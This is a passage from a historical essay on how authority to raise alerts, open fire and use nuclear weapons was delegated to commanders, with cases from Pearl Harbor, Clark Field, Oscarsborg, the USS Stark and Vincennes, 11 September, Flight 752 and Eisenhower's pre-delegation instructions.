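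A comparison between army districts would be fairer. In the Odessa district on the Romanian border, the chief of staff, Matvei Zakharov, later wrote that he had ordered his covering troops out of barracks before the directive reached him. His district had also moved many of its aircraft to field airstrips, and it lost few of them that day. But the attack on that sector was also fairly weak, which limits the comparison. There is good evidence that the navy's method was faster, since the fleets received their alert hours before many army units did. It is much harder to say how many ships the method saved.

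### Pearl Harbor

The American commanders in Hawaii had authority, delegated in advance, to raise readiness without asking Washington. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the army forces that protected it in harbour. The Roberts Commission, whose report the U.S. Senate (1942) printed, found that their joint defence plan could come into force on orders from Washington or by agreement between the local commanders if they saw a threat of hostile action.

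Kimmel and Short had also been warned about the dangers they faced. In January 1941 the Navy Secretary wrote that war might well begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with bombs and torpedoes from aircraft first and sabotage third. Both men received copies. *Critical Period*, part of a later army inquiry, quotes what General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote to Short in February: sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine were "the real perils of the situation".

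On 27 November Marshall warned Short that talks with Japan seemed to be over and that hostilities were possible at any moment. If war could not be avoided, the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act, but this was not to stop Short from defending himself. Marshall ordered him to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians or disclosing his intent, and to report what he had done. The same day, the army's intelligence chief in Washington told Short's headquarters to expect subversive activity.

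Short concluded that the danger he faced was sabotage. The order also called for reconnaissance, but the navy had taken over long-range air patrols earlier that year. According to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of whether the government had treated the two men too harshly, Short assumed that Marshall's staff had worded the order badly and that the navy was already flying the patrols. He replied to Marshall that he had alerted his command against sabotage and was in touch with the navy. Nobody in Washington noticed that he had left out reconnaissance. The next day the War Department sent him another message about sabotage, which he took as a reply to his own. He sent back a long list of precautions and heard nothing back. He later testified that he had read this exchange as tacit agreement.

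The navy was blunter in its message to Kimmel, which it called a war warning. According to *The War Warning of November 27th*, Kimmel's intelligence officer, Captain Edwin Layton, testified that he had a paraphrase delivered to Short, but Short could not remember seeing it. Copple writes that Short's own intelligence section did not receive it. The warning might not have changed Short's mind, because it named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as the likely targets.

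Short had his aircraft parked close together so that a few sentries could guard them against saboteurs, and he kept them on four hours' notice to fly. His anti-aircraft guns stood some distance from their ammunition. He counted on the navy to warn him early enough to change these arrangements. But Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, and he didn't tell Short. Washington had decoded instructions to Japanese agents in Hawaii to report exactly where the American ships lay, but told neither man. Dorn adds that Short apparently never asked whether the navy was flying the patrols his defence relied on.

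The first of two warnings on the morning of 7 December came at about 06:30, when the crew of the destroyer USS *Ward* sighted a small submarine in the prohibited zone outside the harbour. They sank it within about 20 minutes. The ship's report reached the watch officer at the naval base at 07:12, and he told his chief of staff, according to the commission's findings as printed in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The navy sent another destroyer to investigate but did not alert the fleet or the army. The *Ward*'s captain had the authority to sink a submarine, but he had to persuade someone ashore to put the harbour on alert.

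The army's radar stations normally closed at 07:00. The one at Opana stayed on to give an operator more practice, and at 07:02 its two privates picked up a group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre about 15 minutes later. The officer who took the call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was there only for training and observation. He knew that some American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland but had not heard about the submarine, and he told the operators not to worry about the contact. The attack began at 07:55.

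Even if Tyler had recognised the danger, he would have had under 40 minutes to act, and the army's aircraft were on four hours' notice. *Pearl Harbor and Clark Field*, the US Army Air Forces' official account, records that six fighters took off from Wheeler Field 35 minutes after the first bombs. An alarm at 07:17 might have put a similar number in the air in time. It would have helped the gunners more, since warships opened fire within five minutes of the attack while the army's batteries missed the first wave. Short's choice ten days earlier mattered more than Tyler's response that morning.

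The attack killed 2,403 Americans and sank or damaged eight battleships. It also destroyed 87 of the roughly 169 naval aircraft around Oahu and 64 of the army's 231. Japan lost 29 aircraft. Dorn thinks a different use of the available forces might not have prevented the attack but could have made the disaster smaller. Kimmel had too few aircraft to search in every direction for long, but he could have posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. Kimmel and Short both had the power to use their forces better, but neither had all the information held by the other or by Washington.

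### The Philippines

News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached the Philippines hours before Japanese bombers did. General Douglas MacArthur commanded the army there, Brigadier General Richard Sutherland was his chief of staff, and Major General Lewis Brereton led his air force. Brereton had 35 B-17s, about half of them at Clark Field, north of Manila. The rest had moved to Del Monte, on the southern island of Mindanao, out of range of Japanese bombers. Fog on Formosa (now Taiwan), about 500 miles north of Clark, had kept the Japanese aircraft from taking off at dawn.

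The times below, all local, come from *Pearl Harbor and Clark Field* and from the US Army's official history, *The First Days of War*.

| 8 December 1941 | Events |
|---|---|
| 02:30 | A navy operator in Manila picks up the news of Pearl Harbor. |
| About 03:30 | Sutherland hears it from a commercial broadcast and tells MacArthur. |
| About 05:00 | Brereton asks to bomb Formosa. Sutherland tells him to prepare but to wait for MacArthur's authority. |
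| 07:15 | Brereton asks again and gets the same answer. |
| 08:00 to 09:00 | The B-17s at Clark take off without bombs, so that an attack will not catch them on the ground. |
| 10:00 | Brereton asks a third time. Sutherland answers that the attitude is "strictly defensive". |
| 10:14 | MacArthur telephones and leaves the decision to Brereton. |
| 10:45 | Brereton orders a raid for late afternoon. |
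| About 11:30 | The B-17s are back at Clark, loading fuel and bombs. |
| About 11:45 | The air warning centre near Manila sends Clark a warning of approaching bombers. |
| 12:15 to 12:35 | Japanese aircraft attack Clark. Accounts of the exact time differ. |

Japanese bombers and then fighters attacked the field for more than an hour. By evening the Americans had lost about half their B-17s and more than 50 of their P-40 fighters, and 80 men had been killed across all the bases. Japan lost seven fighters.

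The people involved never agreed about who had held the bombers back. Brereton said he had asked repeatedly to send them and Sutherland had refused. In 1945 Sutherland told an interviewer that Brereton had wanted photographs of the targets first, and that the delay was entirely Brereton's doing, but on another occasion he said that he himself had insisted on reconnaissance. MacArthur declared in 1946 that he had never heard of a proposal to attack Formosa, and that such an attack "would have had no chance of success". Yet on the day itself he had radioed Washington that he would launch one the next morning.

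The best evidence is a daily log from Brereton's headquarters, which supplies most of the morning entries in the table and largely supports him. Several of the early entries give the year as 1942, an unlikely mistake in December 1941, so somebody may have typed them up later. The Air Forces' historians still considered the log the record closest to the events. *The First Days of War* is more cautious. It accepts that somebody proposed a raid, that a photographic mission requested by either Brereton or Sutherland replaced it, and that permission came at about 11:00, rather later than in the log. Air Force Magazine's *Disaster in the Philippines* (2019) holds MacArthur and Sutherland chiefly responsible, though it also blames planners in Washington for expecting too much of a small force.

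At 05:30 Washington told MacArthur to carry out the war plan, which included air raids on Japanese bases within range. MacArthur then had the authority to attack, but he did not pass it on for nearly five more hours. Brereton suspected that he was waiting for Japan to strike the Philippines first.

If Brereton had held that power from the outbreak of war, the B-17s would probably have been on their way to Formosa by early morning. They might not have done much good, because they would have flown without fighter escort against more than 500 aircraft, with poor maps of the targets. The fog that grounded the Japanese aircraft might also have hidden them. *The First Days of War* rates the chance of success as extremely remote. *Pearl Harbor and Clark Field* gives the airmen's reply that a B-17 was of little defensive use except to attack, and that the alternative was to leave it on the ground,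 where it might be destroyed.

Whoever was to blame for the delay, much of what went wrong at Clark was a matter of readiness, which the airmen had far more control over. The bombers and most of the fighters had landed to refuel at about the same time. At least four B-17s were parked in a neat line. The officer in charge of air warning said Clark had received his message, but the bomber commander insisted that he had received nothing. One explanation is that the radio operator had gone to lunch. The most useful precaution was the move to Del Monte, which saved 16 B-17s, but the generals quarrelled over that as well. Sutherland said he had ordered all the B-17s south and Brereton had disobeyed. Brereton said he had kept half back to leave room for another bomber group due from the United States.

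### The price of an alert

A higher alert would have done little harm on the day of the attack in any of these cases. But the commanders did not know which day it would be, and they could not stay fully alert indefinitely. The Roberts Commission accepted that Hawaii lacked the forces to keep all its defences on a war footing for long. Kimmel and Short testified that stronger measures in October would have cut back or virtually stopped training while they were trying to prepare crews for war. Daily patrols also wear out aircraft and crews, so a commander free to call alerts could meet the real attack with tired men and half his aircraft under repair.

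Readiness for one danger can reduce readiness for another. Short's alert made his aircraft easier to bomb. Kuznetsov's readiness grades partly avoided this problem because a ship with fuel, ammunition and a full crew is better prepared for most dangers. The power to alert his command would have been of little use to Short if it remained unclear which danger he was alerting it against.

An alert can also alarm the other side. In October Washington had told the Hawaiian commanders to avoid any move that might provoke Japan. The deployments meant to deter Japan carried a similar risk on a larger scale. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* argues that American deterrence failed because it "made a preemptive strike an attractive option". The bombers in the Philippines were close enough to threaten Formosa, which gave Japan a reason to destroy them first.

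The mobilisations of 1914 are the standard example of precautions that led to war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and on 30 July the Tsar ordered the general mobilisation of the Russian army. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could assemble its forces, so it could not let Russia get far ahead in mobilising. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war on Russia. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, stresses how widely Europeans believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. People who believed this could think that mobilising a few days late would lose them the war.

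Historians have disputed the idea that mobilisation itself caused the war. Austria-Hungary had mobilised, fully or in part, several times in the previous decade without setting off a general conflict. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before*, point out that the crises of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 also ended without a great-power war, under similar international and domestic conditions. They attribute part of the difference to the Balkans, where changes in power and alliances had affected the great powers' security. Germany's plan was also unusual because it tied mobilisation to an immediate attack through Belgium. Marc Trachtenberg goes further and argues that leaders understood what general mobilisation meant, and that Russia's leaders ordered it because they had come to think war was unavoidable.

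These objections weaken the case against alerts in general, but there is still a good reason to leave the decision to mobilise with national leaders. Nobody had delegated it in 1914. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day. A general with standing authority to mobilise on warning would have had little reason to stop for the telegram. The pause did not prevent war, but a similar pause might in another crisis.

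The risk that a readiness measure will provoke an opponent depends largely on what the opponent can see and what the measure would enable the force to do. Crews at action stations in their own harbour are hard to mistake for an invasion, and a higher posture for missile defences, such as NATO ordered in 2026, threatens an opponent less than reservists boarding trains for the border. The Soviet directive of 21 June, issued the night before the German invasion, combined two very different measures. Moving troops up to the frontier might have alarmed Germany, but hiding aircraft at field airstrips would have worried it much less, and commanders could have done that days earlier. Hitler had decided on the invasion months before, so neither measure could have provoked it.

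## Authority to open fire: commanders on the spot, 1940 to 2020

At Clark Field, Brereton was waiting for permission to attack an enemy he had already identified. Officers deciding whether to fire in self-defence usually know less. A ship or an aircraft is approaching, they are unsure whose it is or what its crew intends, and they have a few minutes to decide. In the five cases below, the authority held by the people on the spot ranged from full to none, but these differences explain less about the outcomes than one might expect.

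### Oscarsborg, 9 April 1940

Oscarsborg is an island fortress in the narrows of the Oslofjord, about 30 km south of Oslo. In April 1940 Norway was neutral, and its government wanted the forts to mark violations of its neutrality without starting a war. Høiback (2018), in *Å skyte eller ikke skyte* ("To shoot or not to shoot"), describes how little guidance the commanders had. The foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, had privately decided that Norway must never end up on Germany's side, but he could not put this in an order without abandoning neutrality. He also did not tell the armed forces that Britain had promised to help against a German attack. The regulations required a fort commander to fire a warning shot first, but beyond that he had to guess what his government wanted.

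Colonel Birger Eriksen, aged 64 and due to retire that autumn, commanded Oscarsborg. Late on 8 April he heard that unknown ships had passed the outer guard line, and around midnight he heard that forts further out were fighting them. Then the reports stopped. The outer forts gave him the impression that the ships might be sheltering from a battle at sea, which was plausible because the British had laid mines in Norwegian waters the day before. At 03:20 he sent half his men to rest. Minutes later a signal station 11 km down the fjord reported several warships heading north with their lights out.

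The ships approached slowly with the flagship in front, as ships do when they expect no resistance. Some reports called them German, but Eriksen was not certain until afterwards, when he heard survivors singing *Deutschland über alles*. His superior at the Horten naval base had sent him neither information nor new orders. He had enough men for two of his three heavy guns, and only because he had added cooks and other untrained soldiers to the crews. The crews would have no time to reload. Eriksen left his usual post and stood beside the guns because he felt he could not delegate the decision to fire heavy shells at foreign ships. When the officer in charge of the torpedo battery asked for a written order, Eriksen swore at him and told him to shoot.

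Eriksen skipped the warning shot. Two heavy shells set fire to the cruiser *Blücher*, smaller shore guns damaged it further, and two torpedoes sank it. Between 600 and 1,000 people died, and the rest of the squadron turned back.

The *Blücher* was supposed to reach Oslo in time to back with force an ultimatum that the German envoy was delivering to Koht at about that moment. The sinking delayed the capture of the city long enough for the King, the government and parliament to leave. Høiback has little doubt that the government would otherwise have given in that morning, as Denmark's did. Instead Norway fought for two months, and its merchant fleet of about 1,000 ships, with a fifth of the world's tanker tonnage, sailed for the Allies. The Norwegian Defence University College also credits the sinking with allowing King Haakon to reach Britain and continue the resistance from there. The fortress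 surrendered on 10 April.

Eriksen's reputation rests on that result, which he could not have foreseen. Høiback asks how Norwegians would remember him if he had sunk a British minelayer or a French squadron fleeing a lost battle. He would have killed hundreds of men from a friendly country on the same evidence, and might have pushed Norway into the war on the side Koht dreaded. The evidence was fairly good, since darkened warships that had already exchanged fire with other forts were heading for the capital. But Høiback is right that Eriksen replaced his superiors' intentions with his own.

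At Copenhagen the same morning, a German troopship sailed past the Middelgrund fort, which had far more guns than Oscarsborg. The Danish government had decided against resistance. A lieutenant wanted to fire on the ships, but the fort's commander refused. The private at the signal gun, who was on guard duty for the first time, could not get it to fire a warning shot.

In 1949 the Norwegian government made Eriksen's exception a general rule through a royal resolution. It orders every officer to resist an armed attack at once with everything available, even alone, and to ignore orders to stop if the enemy has captured whoever issues them. This pre-delegates engagement authority to every commander in the country. Under the resolution, Eriksen would not have had to worry about his orders, but he would still have had to decide whether the unidentified ships in the fjord were an armed attack.

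### USS *Stark*, 17 May 1987

The frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit her with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 of her crew. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, had all the authority he needed to defend the ship. The formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, reproduces parts of the rules of engagement then in force. They gave a commander the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect his unit against an imminent threat as well as an actual attack, and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

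The crew also had plenty of warning. From about 20:00 they received reports of the Mirage from an American radar aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The report considers the Navy's investigation more authoritative than a parallel one by Congress because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved. At 20:15 Brindel told the tactical action officer, who ran the operations room in his absence, to watch the aircraft closely. Brindel later went up to the bridge, then went to his cabin shortly before 21:00.

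The ship's own radar picked up the Mirage at 21:01. Two minutes later, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The pilot fired his first missile at about 21:07. At around the same time the tactical action officer saw the change of course, sent for the captain and ordered a warning. The first missile struck at 21:09 and the second about half a minute later.

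The crew did not fire a weapon or launch a decoy. The technician who operated the ship's automatic anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet 15 minutes before the attack, and the gun was on standby. The post of weapons control officer was vacant, and the ensign who went to fill it at about 21:07 first had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who was sitting at the console, to get up. As the Mirage approached, the watch had organised to collect data for a routine report, because everyone assumed the aircraft would fly past.

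Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, so the assumption was natural. But a briefer had told the Stark's officers in February that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and intelligence messages had repeated the warning in the week of the attack. This resembles the pattern Betts found in governments, though here it played out within an hour. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended her without her taking the first hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes this finding and reports that the Navy let Brindel and one of his lieutenants resign without courts-martial.

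### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

After the attack on the *Stark*, American commanders revised the rules of engagement for the Gulf to make clear that captains could respond to hostile intent without waiting to be shot at. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described this background to the later disaster in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The old rules had already allowed a response to an imminent threat, so the revision changed the emphasis more than the authority. Captains also knew that Brindel, the *Stark*'s captain, had lost his command after the attack.

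Fourteen months later the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, and climbed towards Dubai on a route that passed over the ship. Rogers's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. He fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after take-off, less than four minutes after he learned of a possible threat. All 290 people on board died.

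The ship's sensors worked, and its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed with a civilian transponder code. But an operator reported a military code, which investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. From then on, several of the crew believed they were watching an F-14, and some called out that it was descending towards the ship. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which was 27 minutes late. The crew repeatedly sent radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit what the crew expected.

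The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was watching the same aircraft under the same rules and judged it to be no threat. The revised rules therefore did not compel anyone to fire, and misread data better explains Rogers's decision. But the rules did allow him to act on that misreading. If he had been required to wait for an attack, the airliner could have passed overhead while his crew still believed it was an F-14. Under that requirement, however, a captain facing a real attack would have to risk being hit first, as the *Stark* was.

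Requiring Rogers to ask first would not have helped either. He told his superior in Bahrain that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and the superior agreed, provided that the ship warned it first. The superior relied mainly on the cruiser's own report of an F-14. Rogers's earlier decision to pursue the gunboats probably did more harm, because it put him in a battle under a civil air route with little time or attention to spare. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

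The Defense Secretary decided against disciplinary action. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Other captains in the Gulf could hardly miss that this officer's career had survived firing at the wrong aircraft, when Brindel's had ended because he failed to fire.

### The shoot-down order, 11 September 2001

Hijackers seized four airliners on the morning of 11 September 2001, and only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot one down. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) was responsible for intercepting them, and its Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), in upstate New York, controlled the fighters. General Larry Arnold, NORAD's regional commander, could launch aircraft on his own initiative but could not authorize them to fire. When news of the first hijacking arrived, he told NEADS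 to launch fighters and "get authorities later", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*.

According to the 9/11 Commission, Vice President Dick Cheney reached the shelter under the White House at about 09:58. He recalled telephoning President George W. Bush soon afterwards to ask what the fighter pilots over Washington should do if a hijacked aircraft would not turn away. Both men said the president had approved shooting it down. No one taking notes in the room recorded this call, which the commissioners placed before 10:10 or 10:15.

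At 10:02 the Secret Service began reporting an aircraft heading for Washington. The aircraft was United 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The Secret Service did not know about the crash because it was relying on a projection of the aircraft's course. Some time between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney agreed at once, and agreed again a few minutes later when the aide said it was 60 miles away. At the suggestion of a White House official, he called the president at 10:18, and the president confirmed the authorization.

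On 11 September 2001, between 10:14 and 10:19, an officer at the White House repeatedly told the Pentagon's command centre that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. The order then passed through NORAD, though the 9/11 Commission could not establish how. At 10:31 Major General Larry Arnold of NORAD had his staff send it out by instant message, but his version allowed fighters to shoot down aircraft "if they do not respond". An airliner with a broken radio would meet Arnold's condition but not the one from the White House.

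NEADS received the order but did not pass it to the pilots. Someone on the operations floor said that the director of operations was refusing it. The NEADS commander later explained that he had not passed it on because he did not know its ramifications, and two of his officers said they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. About 20 minutes earlier, NEADS had told the fighters from Langley Air Force Base, then over Washington, that they had "negative clearance to shoot". Those pilots never received any other engagement order, and were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told the secretary of defense that the pilots had their instructions and had, he believed, already taken out a couple of aircraft.

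Other pilots did receive permission to fire. A Secret Service agent with a telephone at each ear relayed instructions, supposedly from Cheney, to General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base. Wherley translated them into a "weapons free" order, which left the decision to fire to the lead pilot, and gave it to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards. Staff at NORAD's headquarters and the Pentagon's command centre seem not to have known that morning that these fighters were in the air, and Bush and Cheney said they had not known either.

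Earlier delegation could have made a difference to at most one of the four airliners. NEADS had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no notice of the other three before those aircraft crashed. It heard about United 93 at 10:07, after the crash. If the passengers had not fought back, the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so NEADS would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find it, obtain authority and direct fighters to it. NEADS received authority at 10:31. A controller who already held it might have been able to intercept the aircraft, though the commissioners doubted that NORAD could have found it in time.

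The same controller would also have had several chances to order an innocent aircraft shot down. NEADS spent part of the morning pursuing American 11, which had already hit the World Trade Center, and tracked a Delta flight that had not been hijacked. At about 10:30 people in the White House shelter heard of an aircraft only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot it down, but it turned out to be a medical helicopter.

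Later that month the government gave two Air Force generals, one of them Arnold, authority to order a shoot-down if there was no time to reach anyone more senior. This was full pre-delegation. On the day of the attacks, officers at NEADS had received a permission that nobody had planned or rehearsed, and they had to work out for themselves when it applied because the wording did not make that clear.

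### Flight 752, 8 January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defences then waited for an American response, but the government kept the airspace over Tehran open to civil flights. Shortly before 06:15 a surface-to-air missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. According to times reported by FlightGlobal, the aircraft had begun its take-off run less than four minutes earlier. All 176 people on board died. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before it admitted shooting the aircraft down.

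Iran says the crew moved their air defence unit and failed to realign it to north, so every target appeared on a bearing wrong by 107 degrees (105 in the later version). AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that an airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a hostile aircraft or missile heading for Tehran. The operator tried to report it to the coordination centre, could not get through, and fired anyway. The procedure that OPSGROUP quotes from the Iranian report forbids an operator to fire if he cannot reach the centre and has received no order to fire. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), the first missile probably hit the airliner, and the unit fired a second while still tracking it.

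The Guards' aerospace commander, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said shortly after the disaster that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He added that his force had asked for a halt to civil flights that night.

On this account, Iran had not given the operator authority to fire, and he fired anyway. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, set up a Forensic Team to examine the claim. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, the team did not deny that the operator made mistakes, but it considered it implausible that he had so little supervision. Military procedure would normally place a unit like his under an immediate commander connected to the wider air-defence network, and that commander should have noticed a 105-degree error. There was time to notice it, because the unit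 had probably been running for more than six hours and nine other flights had left the same airport that day.

The missile system cannot easily tell an airliner from a cruise missile by itself, so its crew needed the network. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, notes that the civil-military coordination centre had civilian radar data and the flight's details, but that Iran did not explain how this information was supposed to reach the unit. Another chapter, *Other Claims*, discusses the rest of the crew. Someone beside the operator, or one level above him, could have asked whether he had permission.

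Ukraine's criticism was harsher. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called Iran's final report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes, and the secretary of its security council said he believed the attack was deliberate. The Canadian investigators found no evidence of premeditation. Their narrower complaint is more convincing because it rests on how such units normally work. Iran put nearly all the blame on the most junior person involved and withheld the evidence that would show whether his superiors had given him more freedom that night than the written procedure allowed. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile system to prison and gave nine others shorter terms.

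### Too high, too low or neither

| Case | Authority on the spot | What they knew | Time available | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscarsborg | Warning shots; unclear beyond that | Darkened warships, nationality uncertain | Under an hour, with minutes to fire | Fired to sink | King and government escaped |
| *Stark* | Full right of self-defence | An Iraqi fighter was approaching | 8 minutes on own radar | Did not fire | 37 killed |
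| *Vincennes* | Full right of self-defence | Mistook a climbing airliner for an F-14 | Under 4 minutes | Fired | 290 killed |
| 11 September | None until 10:31 at NEADS | Late and often false reports | 6 to 16 minutes, had United 93 flown on | Order not passed on | No shoot-down; passengers had stopped United 93 |
| Flight 752 | None without an order, by Iran's account | Wrong bearing, no reply from the centre | 10 seconds, according to the Guards | Fired twice | 176 killed |

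Only 11 September is a clear example of authority held at too high a level, and even there late information did more damage than late permission. Oscarsborg would have been another if Eriksen had followed the regulations. In both cases, the government had reserved the decision or left it vague because it had not imagined the attack that came. More authority would not have helped the officers on the *Stark*, because they did not believe they were in danger.

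Failures that came from holding authority too low are harder to find. The *Vincennes* is the obvious candidate, but the admiral who would have decided in Rogers's place agreed with him. Wherley's order on 11 September was riskier in principle because it gave a lead pilot the power to fire over a crowded city on third-hand instructions, though no harm came of it. If Iran's account is true, the authority over flight 752 was held at the right level and the operator ignored the rule. A technical lock on the launcher might have stopped him, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire whenever its communications link failed during a real attack.

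Misidentification killed 466 people in the two airliners and also led American Patriot batteries to shoot down allied aircraft in 2003. Moving the decision to someone more senior prevents such mistakes only when that person has independent evidence. Rogers's superior had little besides the report from the *Vincennes*, so his approval did little to guard against error. In 2020, the coordination centre in Tehran had the airliner's flight plan and its track on civilian radar, and somebody there could have identified the aircraft for the operator if his call had gone through.

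## Authority to use nuclear weapons

The operator who fired on flight 752 had lost contact with his coordination centre, and his written procedure required him to hold fire in that case. A state can accept such a rule for one air-defence unit because other units will go on fighting. If it applied the same rule to its whole nuclear force, an enemy could disable that force by killing one person or cutting a few cables. The bombers and submarines would survive, but nobody would be allowed to use them. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Narang calls this "failing impotent" and observes that some states cannot tolerate it.

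Such a force satisfies the "never" requirement of Peter Feaver's always/never problem but fails the "always" requirement. Spare launch codes, airborne command posts and advance instructions make retaliation more certain, but each gives more people the means or the permission to launch. A few measures help meet both requirements, such as communications that survive an attack and submarines that can wait days before responding, but the United States had little of either in the 1950s.

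An enemy can be deterred even if the real arrangements for retaliation are shaky, as long as it believes that retaliation would follow. Safeguards against unauthorised use, however, have to work every day, whatever anyone believes. Secret delegation is therefore an odd choice, since the state runs the risk of an unauthorised launch but gets little deterrence from an arrangement the enemy doesn't know about.

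Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. To have weapons ready at all times, a state must remove some of their safeguards, and it does so when tensions are highest.

### Eisenhower's instructions

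*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (The President and the Bomb), which President Dwight Eisenhower approved in March 1956, reserved to him any decision to authorise nuclear use in advance. He made the first such decision on 18 April, when he authorised the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over the United States and its coastal approaches, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council.

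The authorisation of 22 May 1957 went much further, adding defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A February draft, summarised by The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (1957), limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and told them to report any use to the president immediately. The new powers took effect only in late 1959, after the State and Defense Departments had agreed on detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them.

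Eisenhower spent much time tightening the wording of his instructions allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons without his prior approval. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He expected six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defense secretary to meet the commanders in person and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

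The commanders given this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of the Atlantic and European commands. The 1957 authorisation allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but by December 1958 Eisenhower wanted no one at that level to have the authority without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington that obtained the documents.

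Control may have been looser in practice. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command as a RAND analyst around 1960, later wrote that its commander had delegated his authority to use nuclear weapons to subordinates. Radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of most days, so one of the conditions for acting alone was often met in peacetime.

The other condition was an attack, and Lay's memorandum shows how hard that was to define. The 1958 draft called it a hostile assault large enough to threaten the security of the United States or its major forces. One of its examples was a submarine trying to enter a major American harbour submerged. Another clause let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might one day attack American forces. If one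 did, the clause could have allowed an officer as uncertain as Eriksen was at Oscarsborg to respond by using a nuclear weapon against a country that had none.

The instructions that emerged by May 1960 listed the attacks that would allow commanders to use nuclear weapons under pre-delegated authority, from submarine-launched missiles to a major assault on an area abroad that large American forces occupied. For forces overseas, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. Burr notes that if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander would have had the authority to use nuclear weapons first.

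Each commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. In the Office of the Historian's partly declassified *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs also warned the commander of Strategic Air Command not to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". Before he could retaliate, someone had to confirm by a set procedure that a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened. In a parallel order, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told that commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

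The clearest account of the duty to consult comes from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson. His September 1964 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* summarised the version of pre-delegated authority then in force, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Situation | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president |
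|---|---|---|
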